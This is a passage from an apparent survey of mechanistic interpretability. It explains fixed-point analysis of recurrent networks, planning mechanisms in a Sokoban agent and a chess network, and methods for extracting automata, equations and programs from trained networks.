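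It remains unclear whether the noisy networks use their waves. A researcher could test this by removing the waves from the original networks and measuring accuracy on the correctly labelled training pairs. If accuracy fell sharply, the networks would be relying partly on addition and partly on memorized answers. If it hardly changed, Swaroop would have recovered an algorithm that the weights contain but the networks do not use.

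## Networks that compute over many steps

The transformers that learned modular addition answer in a single pass, so we could follow their calculation from the input weights to the output weights. A recurrent network applies the same weights again at every step. They show how its hidden state changes in one step, but its method may only become apparent over hundreds of steps. Researchers therefore treat the network as a dynamical system, a rule for moving a point through a space. The point is the hidden state h, with one coordinate per unit, and the rule is

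h_next = F(h, x),

where x is the current input.

### Fixed points and eigenvalues

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed starting with the states that barely change. With the input held constant, often at zero, the researcher searches for states that minimise

q(h) = ½‖F(h) − h‖²,

which is half the squared distance the state moves in one step. If q is zero, h is a fixed point and the state stays there. If q is merely small, h is a slow point, which can also serve as a memory because the task lasts for only a limited number of steps. The search starts from many states that the network visits while doing its task. It also finds unstable fixed points, which a researcher would miss by just running the network and waiting for it to settle.

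Close to a fixed point, the network's update rule is approximately linear. One step multiplies a small displacement by a table of numbers, the Jacobian, which records how much each unit's next value depends on each unit's current value. Along certain directions, a step only stretches or shrinks the displacement, by a factor called the eigenvalue. After k steps, the displacement is λᵏ times its original value, where λ is the eigenvalue. A displacement with an eigenvalue of 0.2 has almost vanished after three steps, one with an eigenvalue of 1 lasts indefinitely, and one with an eigenvalue of 2 grows until the linear approximation fails.

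A network with two units can use this to keep a running total. Its rule is

new h₁ = 0.6h₁ + 0.4h₂ + x

new h₂ = 0.4h₁ + 0.6h₂.

Suppose a network reads a review one word at a time, and its input is 1 for a positive word, −1 for a negative word and 0 for any other word.

| Word | Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| food | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| lovely | 1 | 1.52 | 0.48 | 2 |
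| staff | 0 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 2 |
| awful | −1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1 |
| music | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |

The sum of the two units is always the number of positive words minus the number of negative ones. With no input, q = 0.16(h₁ − h₂)², so every state in which the units are equal is a fixed point, and these states form a line. Raising both units by the same amount moves the state along the line, and the rule preserves that change, so the eigenvalue in that direction is 1. The other eigenvalue is 0.2, because a difference between the units puts the state off the line, and the rule shrinks that difference to a fifth of its size at each step. Each positive or negative word moves the state off this line, called a line attractor, and the state then returns to it at a new point that records the new total.

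The first eigenvalue has to be very close to 1, because at 0.99 the network would lose half its total in 69 steps. The direction of the input matters too, because an input that raised one unit and lowered the other equally would have no lasting effect.

This network is linear, so its Jacobian is the same everywhere. Nonlinear networks can have separate fixed points with different eigenvalues. For example, a single unit with the rule new h = tanh(2h + x) can store one bit. With no input, it has fixed points at about −0.96, 0 and 0.96. The outer two are stable, with eigenvalues of 0.17. The middle one has an eigenvalue of 2, so the state moves away from it, and it forms the boundary between the two stored values. If the state is at −0.96, an input of 3 for one step moves it to 0.80, and it then settles at 0.96. An input of 1.9 moves it only to −0.015, so it returns to −0.96.

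Sussillo and Barak found the same arrangement in a trained network of 1,000 units that stores three bits. Brief pulses of 1 or −1 arrive on three inputs, and each output has to hold the sign of the latest pulse on its own input. Starting from 600 states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of three bits. Sixteen had a single unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To test whether the network uses the points with one unstable direction, they gradually increased the size of a pulse that flips one bit. As the pulse grew, the network's state passed closer to one of these points and then switched to the new memory, as it should if the point lies on the boundary between the two memories.

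### Counting good and bad words

The running total in the two-unit example is close to what Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) found in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained four designs of recurrent network to tell positive reviews from negative ones in three collections. Their main example is an LSTM, a widely used design, trained on Yelp reviews. The activity of its individual units looked hard to interpret, but two or three dimensions captured about 90 per cent of the variation in its hidden state. By minimising q, they found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve that lined up with the weights that read out the answer.

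At these points, the slowest direction had an eigenvalue λ of about 0.999, which corresponds to a time constant of about 1,000 words. (The time constant, −1/ln λ, is the number of steps in which a displacement shrinks to 37 per cent of its size.) The next two directions had time constants of about 100 words, and the rest faded faster. Since the average review had about 175 words, only a few directions could carry information from the beginning to the end. The slowest one ran along the curve. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions along the curve, and neutral words hardly moved it.

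*Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) reports that the attractor of a network that sorts texts into N categories generally has N − 1 dimensions, so three categories would need a triangle instead of the line used for two.

A network that only kept a tally would ignore word order, so it should do about as well as a classifier that counts words. On film reviews from IMDB, the word-counting classifier classified 88.5 per cent correctly and the recurrent networks between 86.9 and 88.0 per cent, so a tally could account for the networks' whole performance. On Yelp, however, the LSTM scored 95.1 per cent and the word-counting classifier 93.4 per cent. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that the LSTM also handled phrases such as "not bad". Their linear approximation could not show this, because it adds up the effects of separate words,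 so "not" cannot reverse the effect of "bad".

*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined how a network handles modifier words, using an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the next four. The network kept a running total of sentiment along a line attractor, with one eigenvalue very close to 1. The line alone does not explain the effect of the modifiers, which depends on other directions that decay quickly, some associated with "extremely" and others with "not". These words briefly move the state away from the line, and while it is away, the network responds differently to the words that follow.

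The linear account also can't replace the network. At each step, it predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of about 10 per cent. These errors accumulated over many steps, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM, so the poor result came from approximation errors, not a limit on what linear models can do.

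### One ring for several tasks

*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) uses fixed points to find out whether a network reuses the same mechanisms for different tasks. In one task, MemoryPro, the network receives a direction, has to remember it after the stimulus disappears, and then responds in that direction. Apart from noise, the inputs stay constant within each period of the task, so each period has its own set of fixed points. According to *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, these constant inputs make such networks well suited to fixed-point analysis.

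In a network of 256 units, the fixed points of the memory period formed a ring whose positions each stood for a direction. A displacement along the ring neither grew nor shrank, while any other displacement faded. The fixed points of the response period also formed a ring, but only this one affected the network's output through the output weights. To see whether these were the same ring, Driscoll and colleagues mixed the inputs for the two periods in steps of 5 per cent and searched for fixed points at each mixture. They found a ring every time, and it moved smoothly from one mixture to the next. The signal to respond therefore seems to rotate a single ring from a position where it doesn't affect the output to one where it does.

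Driscoll and colleagues next trained a network on both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, in which the correct response is in the direction opposite the stimulus. The network used one ring for both tasks. While the stimulus was present, an unstable fixed point sent the state towards a different place depending on the task. The ring then stored the required response in the same way in both tasks. They call reusable structures like this dynamical motifs. Networks almost ten times as large, with no noise, still shared motifs, so sharing is not just a way to save space. In networks trained on 15 tasks, with units whose activity could only be positive, clusters of units carried out the motifs, and disabling a cluster caused selective deficits.

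Motifs are therefore good candidates for the parts of a recurrent network, at a scale between a single unit and the whole network. It is less clear how similar they are across networks. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared many networks trained on the three-bit task and other tasks. For each network, it graphed the fixed points and the probability of moving between them. Such a graph resembles an automaton, a program with a finite list of states. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, concludes from this research that the weights differ widely but the arrangement of fixed points is the same. Driscoll and colleagues, however, found that the exact configuration of fixed points varied across their networks, although the sharing of motifs was consistent.

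### When fixed points are a poor guide

A fixed point is defined for a particular constant input. A network that reads text receives a new input at every step, and the points found with zero input may not exist for any real word. Sussillo and Barak faced a milder form of this problem in a 200-unit network that generates a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, which a constant input specifies. Each frequency had its own fixed point, which existed only for the matching input. The state also circled at a distance from the point, where the linear approximation was not guaranteed to hold. It worked well in this case, since the rotation speed calculated from the eigenvalues closely matched the required frequency.

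*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method by fitting polynomials to the slow motion of the state on a low-dimensional surface around a steady state. The polynomials capture nonlinear behaviour that eigenvalues miss, but the approach still depends on the state staying near such a surface. A calculation that takes only a few steps may never bring the state near a fixed or slow point.

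### A network that plans in Sokoban

Researchers have explained much more of the mechanism in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, working from its weights. The player walks around a grid and must push boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that learned the game from rewards alone, on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. The training method included no model of the game or search procedure. The trained network solves 99.3 per cent of ordinary levels, 76.6 per cent of medium ones and 42.8 per cent of hard ones.

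There was already good evidence that the network forms plans. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, reported that it solves 4.7 per cent more levels when it runs for six extra steps before its first move. A probe on its hidden state predicted where boxes would move up to 50 steps later with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Unlike the readouts from the simulated foragers, this probe passed a causal test, because changing the activations it relied on often changed the network's moves accordingly. The network also tends to walk in circles early in a level. Its plan changes 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times, so the circling probably serves to give it more time to compute.

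The later study showed that the probe was unnecessary. The network runs its three recurrent layers three times per move. Each layer's hidden state has 32 channels, each a grid with one activation per square of the level. The team inspected all 96 channels and sorted them into groups. To get the scores in the table, they changed a group's activations on 10,000 moves and counted how often the network switched to a move the team had chosen.

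| Group | Channels | What a strong activation at a square means | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box on this square will move in the channel's direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | The player will leave this square in the channel's direction | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of several directions | – |
| Grid next action | 4 | The player, now on this square, will move in the channel's direction | 98.9% |
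| Pooled next action | 4 | The same next move, copied to every square | 99.7% |
| Entity | 8 | Usually a target, sometimes a box or the player | – |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No clear pattern | – |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels, which hold the plan. To read the plan for a box, we look up which direction is active at its square, move one square that way and repeat. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and long-term channels cover those from 10 to 50 moves ahead. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the short-term channels hold the earlier push and the long-term channels hold the later one.

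### How the plan grows

The network extends its plans with kernels, small tables of weights that it applies the same way at every square. A forward kernel for "right" copies activation in the "right" channel one square to the right, and a backward kernel copies it one square to the left. In a simplified corridor with a box on square 1 and a target on square 7, the box has to move right from each of squares 1 to 6. The plus signs mark the squares where the "right" channel is active.

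| Square | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | + | | | | | + | |
| After one update | + | + | | | + | + | |
| After two updates | + | + | + | + | + | + | |

The first row comes from weights that detect boxes and targets in the picture of the level. The plan then grows forward from the box and backward from the target until the two parts meet. Other kernels let the plan turn corners by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so the plan tends to go straight until something blocks it. Negative contributions at targets and walls stop the plan from growing past them.

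Negative values also remove bad plans. If a path runs into a wall, the wall produces a negative activation, and the same kernels that extended the path carry this value back along it. In one 20 × 20 level, a path growing back from the target reached a wall, turned and hit another wall. The negative value then cancelled the last part of the path, and a different turn replaced it and led to the solution. When the team changed the negative values at the wall to positive ones, the network planned a route straight through the wall. When they repeated this change in similar situations from 512 levels, it prevented a path from fading in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. The team notes that negative values in short-term channels also serve other purposes.

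One of those purposes is to choose between paths. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, so a small lead grows until only one direction remains. On a level with two equally good routes, only one normally stayed active after two steps. When the researchers removed the weights connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active. Long-term channels aren't involved in this suppression, so the network can keep a plan for later that conflicts with the current one.

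To turn the plan into a move, the network copies a box's path to the agent channels, shifted by one square because the player has to stand behind the box. The grid-next-action channels pick out the direction at the player's square, and the pooled channels pass it to the output.

### How good the evidence is

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the division into path channels and other channels by erasing what a channel had stored from previous steps and letting the network recompute its value from the current picture. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6 per cent, while doing it to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Because the larger drop might have come from erasing more channels, the team also tested a random 37 of the path channels, which reduced the rate by 41.3 per cent. The network's memory of its plan is therefore mostly, but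 not entirely, in the path channels.

The intervention scores support the labels to different degrees. The near-perfect scores for the next-action channels are unsurprising, because those channels sit just before the output. The 86.3 per cent score for box movement is more informative, but it is within the margins of error of the 82.5 per cent reached by the earlier box probe. For agent movement, reading the channels directly raised the score from 20.7 to 53.2 per cent. The team attributes the remaining failures to moves on which the player is pushing a box, because the agent channels don't determine the action on those moves.

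Four other networks, trained from different random seeds, had between 28 and 36 channels that an automatic method could label, compared with 38 in the main network. All four had short-term and long-term plans and similar extension kernels, and most showed clear competition between directions. This is good evidence that the training method usually leads to the same solution, although the comparison relies on labels and averaged weights rather than new ablations. The labelling method also makes errors, and its F1 score, which accounts for missed channels and false alarms, was 73.7 per cent for the box and agent channels in the main network.

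In the most impressive test, the team used the explanation to repair a failure. They had trained the network only on 10 × 10 levels, and they replaced its final layers with a small readout to run it on larger ones. On a 40 × 40 level, its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares, much as a running total fades when its eigenvalue is below 1. The team multiplied the kernels that maintain and extend the hidden state by a constant, and the network solved the level. The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but the appendix reports success with 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4, with chaotic activations elsewhere. The repair worked because the team knew which weights carry the plan. Scaling all the weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well.

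### What remains unexplained in the planner

The 21 unlabelled channels may not matter much, since they are among the 37 whose erasure had a fairly small effect. The labels for the 29 combined channels are rather vague. The clean extension kernels are averages, and most of the individual kernels don't show the ideal pattern exactly. The account doesn't explain how the network switches between boxes to save steps, or why moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

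It is also debatable whether the network searches, in the sense of comparing several plans and choosing the one with the highest value. The 2024 study looked for a representation of each plan's value and did not find one. The later study argues that the path activations act as a kind of value, because the network chooses the path with the stronger activations. In one experiment, the network started with two partly built paths, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer path. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. The network tends to take whichever path connects first and most strongly. Paths grow at the same speed, so this is usually the shortest path, even though the activations don't represent length.

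Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal by internal optimisation. The network builds, rejects and selects plans, but it does so through competition between paths as they grow. If optimisation requires scoring complete plans against a goal, this is at best a borderline case.

### Look-ahead in chess networks

The best evidence of similar behaviour in a larger network comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it chooses a move in one pass. Because it keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, researchers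 can look for information about future moves in the activations for the squares where those moves would end.

The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker network does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, the activations on h4 should affect its choice of first move. To test this, they made small changes to each position that affected the best move, then patched the resulting activations into the network's run on the original position, one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the square of the follow-up move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect among unrelated squares averaged 0.55.

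One attention head often carries information from the square of the follow-up move to the square of the first move. Setting the single attention value linking these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, and had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 values together. A probe could also identify the follow-up move's square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

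Another experiment is harder to explain by memorisation of common combinations, which might also lead a network to store the squares involved. Some heads attend along the lines on which a particular piece moves. When the researchers blocked information leaving the follow-up square through the heads for the piece that would land there, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that the network works out what the piece could do from its new square.

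Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves of a sequence, counting both players' moves. The evidence weakened with distance, and the seventh move seemed close to the limit. The same head responded to similar patterns of squares at different points in a sequence, which suggests a general mechanism. In puzzles with two first moves of about equal strength, damaging the information about one move's follow-up often made the network favour the other. Cruz could not determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. Nobody has found weights in Leela that generate future moves the way the Sokoban kernels extend a path.

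Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output stage to the activations at each layer to see which move it would play if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move was the top choice at a middle layer but not in the final output. Repeating Jenner and colleagues' experiments on these puzzles gave similar results, with somewhat smaller effects, so look-ahead was still working. In 63.4 per cent of the puzzles, the correct move was still ahead just before the last layer of ordinary neurons.

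The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of these puzzles, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. The later layers in general shifted towards safer play. To test whether this shift caused the mistakes, the researchers steered the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered the correct move in 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. The training objective doesn't seem to be the cause. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on these positions, it put 93.1 per cent of the weight on the correct move on average.

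An explanation that covered only the look-ahead mechanism would therefore have predicted the wrong move in thousands of puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same steering solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved, so the later layers' caution sometimes helps. Sandmann and colleagues have not identified how the network implements this caution.

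## Rewriting the solution as a program or an equation

A program or an equation is a stricter explanation than a description of channels and kernels, because anyone can run it on a new input and compare its output with the network's. Researchers have extracted such programs since the 1990s, mostly from small networks trained on a single task. The recurring difficulty is that a program can give the right answers without working the way the network does.

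### Finite automata from recurrent networks

A finite automaton reads one symbol at a time, looks up its next state in a table, and accepts or rejects the string based on its final state. A recurrent network also updates a state with each symbol, but its hidden state can take a vast number of values. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, observed that these values tend to form clusters in trained networks, and treated groups of clusters as the states of an automaton.

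The method divides the range of each unit's activation into q equal intervals, which gives qᴺ cells for N units. The search starts from the network's initial state, tries every possible next symbol, and records which cell the hidden state lands in. It continues from each new cell until no more appear. A standard algorithm then merges states that give the same output for every further input.

Suppose a network with a single unit has to accept strings that contain an odd number of ones. Its activation starts at 0.15, moves to 0.9 after the first 1 and to 0.35 after the second, then alternates between 0.9 and 0.35 with each further 1. Zeros don't change it. With q = 4, the search finds three occupied cells.

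| State | Activation | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | 0 to 0.25 | A | B | No |
| B | 0.75 to 1 | B | C | Yes |
| C | 0.25 to 0.5 | C | B | No |

States A and C both reject, and each leads back to itself after a 0 and to B after a 1. Merging them leaves two states, "even" and "odd". The search would have found those two states directly with q = 2. With q = 1 it would have found only one, which is too few for the task.

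The result therefore depends on q. Omlin and Giles found that one network can yield several automata that all classify the training strings correctly. They preferred small values of q, aiming to find the automaton closest to the language behind the training data, which isn't always the one closest to the network. In one experiment, their best-trained networks misclassified an average of 0.84 per cent of strings with up to 15 symbols, but 4.59 per cent of random strings with 1,000 symbols, because the internal states became unstable over long strings. An automaton that captured the language perfectly would make none of these errors, so it couldn't explain them.

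Cleaning up the table can also hide errors. Two hidden states in the same cell sometimes lead to different cells after the same symbol. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) describes a common remedy, keeping only the more frequent transition, but the rarer one may be where the network goes wrong. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), which studies networks trained on parity, instead merges hidden states only if they lie within a small distance of each other. This helps only if states that start close together stay close as the network reads more symbols.

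Extraction is more convincing when it finds mistakes that nobody knew about. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) applied it to networks with 100 per cent accuracy on their training and test data. Some had not learned the intended language, and the method produced new strings that they misclassified.

### From hidden states to Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) presents MIPS, a method that automates every step from training a recurrent network to writing a Python program. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that does the task with 100 per cent accuracy, since a smaller network leaves less to explain.

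Many sets of weights compute the same function, so MIPS then chooses a simpler one. If the hidden state updates linearly, for instance, we can mix its entries together and undo the mixing at the output without changing any answer. MIPS also rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. For a network that adds up the last five numbers, the program extracted without this simplification was full of constants such as 190 and 480. With it, the program stored the last five numbers in five variables and added them.

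The next step turns hidden states into whole numbers or bits. If the hidden values are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5. The values are therefore 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2, and the network is storing 1, 2, 4 and 5. If the hidden states form 2, 4 or 8 clusters, the clusters may stand for one, two or three bits. MIPS tries every way of assigning bits to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

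For binary addition, the network reads one bit from each number at a time, starting with the smallest place value. Its hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS interpreted as two bits, a and b. With four states and four possible pairs of input bits, the transition table has 16 rows. MIPS looked for the shortest formulas that fit the table, and found

new a = b XOR c XOR d

new b = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0,

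where c and d are the input bits and XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ. The output is a, and b is the carry. Adding 3 and 6 shows that this is the method children learn for column addition.

| Place value | Bit of 3 (c) | Bit of 6 (d) | Carry in (b) | Output (new a) | Carry out (new b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

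The output bits give 1 + 8 = 9. MIPS inserts the formulas into a loop and prints the result as Python.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks that a recurrent network had learned perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples, but failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. MIPS recovered running addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 through 8. It failed on some tasks because noise put a few wrong numbers in the table, so no short formula fitted it. It failed on others, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, because the network stored a continuous quantity instead of a whole number.

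Michaud and colleagues also used a program verifier to prove that the extracted adder is correct for any binary numbers. The proof applies only to the program, so the network might still fail on numbers much longer than those in its tests, as Omlin and Giles's networks did. The clusters and the transitions between them come from the network, but MIPS selects the formulas. The network calculates each transition with layers of ordinary units, and the program doesn't describe how.

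### Equations for the parts of a network

Symbolic regression doesn't need discrete states. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) applied it to graph networks, which represent objects such as planets as points and pass lists of numbers, called messages, between them. A formula for the whole network would have too many variables to search for, but each message depends on only two objects. The team trained the network to use as few numbers per message as possible, then recovered known force laws from the messages. They had already built the assumption that objects act on each other in pairs into the network's design, which may help explain why this search succeeded and the search on the orbit transformer's predictions failed.

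The same method produced a new formula for the concentration of dark matter in a simulation. The formulas it extracted predicted unfamiliar data better than the networks did, which makes them more useful to a physicist but less accurate as descriptions of the networks, at least on those data.

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) redesigned the transformer to make this kind of extraction easier. In their Discrete Transformer, each attention head learns to copy a single number from a single position, and each small group of neurons takes only two numbers as input. The network adds each result to a list as a separate variable. To extract a program, the team tests whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent value, and runs symbolic regression on each group of neurons.

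In one task, the network had to report whether the current bit x and the previous bit p differ. The extracted code first calculated

v = 3.57(p − 0.41)(x − 0.41) − 0.61

and then the output −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17p. Multiplying this out gives about 0.99(x + p) − 2.00xp + 0.01, which rounds to x + p − 2xp. For two ones the formula gives 0, and for a one and a zero it gives 1.

This formula gives the same outputs as the two small networks a − 2b and c + d when the inputs are zeros and ones. When both inputs are 2, it gives −4, while the networks give −2 and 0. Symbolic regression fitted only to zeros and ones could therefore have returned any of the three formulas for any of the three networks.

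The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers. They also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS can't handle. They failed badly on division by 3 and on motion in a magnetic field. On binary addition they were 99 per cent accurate, compared with 100 per cent for MIPS. Like the results from the weight-sparse transformers, these results are weak evidence about ordinary networks.

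### Decompiling ordinary transformers

RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. "Select" scores pairs of positions and "aggregate" averages values using those scores, as an attention head does. Other operations act on each position separately, as neurons do. Researchers can compile a RASP program into a transformer to get a network whose algorithm they already know. But *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that compiled networks use only hard attention, in which a head either attends to a position or ignores it, and often have more layers than they need. A method that works on compiled networks may therefore fail on trained ones.

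Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked in the opposite direction, starting from small transformers trained in the ordinary way. They first rewrote the network as a program in a dialect of RASP, with a separate variable for each path information can take through the layers. The program matches the network exactly if fixed multiplications can replace the network's rescaling steps. However, it is too long to be readable, because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. For one four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the program had 16,201,616 lines.

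The team then removes every line that has little effect on the output, and replaces the remaining tables of weights with simple rules, such as "select the previous position", wherever this doesn't change the behaviour. This reduced the 16 million lines to three, which count how often each character occurs, turn the counts into scores and output the character with the highest score.

A program for copying strings that have no repeated characters was nearly as short. It labels each position with the character before it, then looks for the position whose label matches the current character. When copying "CAB", after writing C, it finds the position labelled C, which holds A, and writes A. An induction head works the same way, but an automatic procedure produced this program, and it applies to strings of any length the network accepts.

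Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program makes the same predictions as the network, at every position that matters, on at least 90 per cent of inputs. They trained the networks on strings of up to about 50 characters and tested them on strings of up to 150. Among tasks where a network performed well on the longer strings, decompilation succeeded for all 8 algorithmic tasks and 9 of the 14 formal-language tasks. It failed for all 6 tasks where the networks performed poorly on the longer strings.

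The team argues that those six networks probably have no short program to find. That is plausible, but the method can also miss a short program that exists. For strings of correctly nested brackets, it worked on networks trained with maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 but not 3, where replacing the rescaling steps changed the network's behaviour too much. It seems unlikely that only the depth-3 network lacked a short algorithm. The successes are more informative, partly because some of the programs differed from the textbook version. The depth-4 network compared the numbers of opening and closing brackets, but the depth-2 and depth-12 networks gave the two kinds different weights and corrected for this later.

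### Minimal and idealised networks

Another approach is to simplify the network until its algorithm is easy to derive. *AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026) applies this approach to networks that keep learning after training. In these networks, some weights stay fixed and others change during use. After each answer, a small control network receives feedback and produces a signal that determines how much the adjustable weights change.

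In one task, a network learns a ranking. It is trained on pairs of neighbouring items, such as A and B or B and C, with feedback on which ranks higher. It is then tested on pairs that never appeared together in training, such as B and E. Networks with one control signal got 90 per cent of these new pairs right, and networks with two got 99 per cent.

To find the algorithm, Levine and colleagues retrained the networks with fewer and fewer parts until they reached the simplest design that still did the task. They recorded this network's activity and replaced irregular parts with ideal ones, checking that the network still did the task. For example, they set the control signal to zero after every correct answer and to a fixed value after every error. They then worked out mathematically what the idealised network does.

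The network keeps a number for each item and compares two items by subtracting one number from the other. A higher-ranked item should have a lower number. Suppose A ranks above B, but A's number is 0.10 and B's is 0. The difference is 0.10, so the network wrongly chooses B. With a learning rate of 0.7, it then lowers A's number and raises B's by 0.07 each. The numbers are now 0.03 and 0.07, so the next answer will be right. Once all neighbouring items are in order, B's number will usually be lower than E's too, but not always, because the network keeps separate numbers for an item on the left and on the right, and these match only on average.

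The derived algorithm can't be the whole explanation of the larger networks, because they could also join two lists. After learning A to D and E to H separately, and then being shown only that D ranks above E, they correctly ranked 92 to 98 per cent of new pairs with one item from each list, although their training had included only single lists. The algorithm changes only the two items shown, so comparing D with E would not change how it ranks C against F.

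Levine and colleagues found that linking required a second set of changeable weights. The network uses one set to retrieve items that appeared earlier alongside the current ones, and the other to retrieve the results of those comparisons, so a new result for D also affects the items it was compared with before. They proved that, under idealised conditions, a single comparison is enough to join the lists. They did not analyse the networks with two control signals, which had the highest scores on both tasks.

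### Checking a program against the network

A program's accuracy on the task is a poor measure of how well it describes a network. Suppose the answers are yes or no, and the program and the network are each right on 95 per cent of inputs. They could agree on every input, or on only 90 per cent if their errors never coincide. If the program is instead always right, it agrees with the network on 95 per cent of inputs but reproduces none of the network's errors. Swaroop's reconstructions of networks that had failed to learn addition were an extreme case.

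Researchers should therefore measure agreement with the network, as Huang and colleagues did, but report it separately for inputs that the network gets wrong. If a network is 95 per cent accurate, a program that is always correct will agree with it on 95 per cent of inputs and pass their 90 per cent threshold, yet predict none of the network's mistakes. The test should also include inputs unlike those used to extract the program, such as longer strings or larger numbers, because programs that agree on familiar inputs can give different outputs on these.

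Even complete agreement leaves the method open. In a task based on the motion of a spring, the Discrete Transformer usually learned the rule

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ.

When Zhang and colleagues hid the last two values of y from it, the network learned

yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁

instead. Substituting the first rule into itself gives the second, so on genuine data the two always give the same answer. To find out which one a network uses, a researcher could raise its stored value of yₜ₋₁ by 1 and leave everything else alone. The answer should rise by 1 under the first rule and stay the same under the second. Similarly, moving the adder's hidden state from "no carry" to "carry" should flip the next output bit, whatever the input bits are.

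A program can also describe a network's design without describing its weights. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, distinguish an algorithm that fits every network of a given design from one that depends on a network's weights. Comparing a trained network with an untrained copy, which is a useful check on learned features, also helps to tell these cases apart.

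### Teaching people, and learning about the world

Some researchers extract explanations to learn about the task itself. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player, so it may use ideas that people don't know. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas by searching AlphaZero's activations for directions that distinguish its chosen line of play from weaker ones. They kept the directions that seemed new compared with human games and that another network could learn from examples, then picked positions that illustrated each one.

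Four grandmasters first tried to solve some of these positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the final round than in the first.

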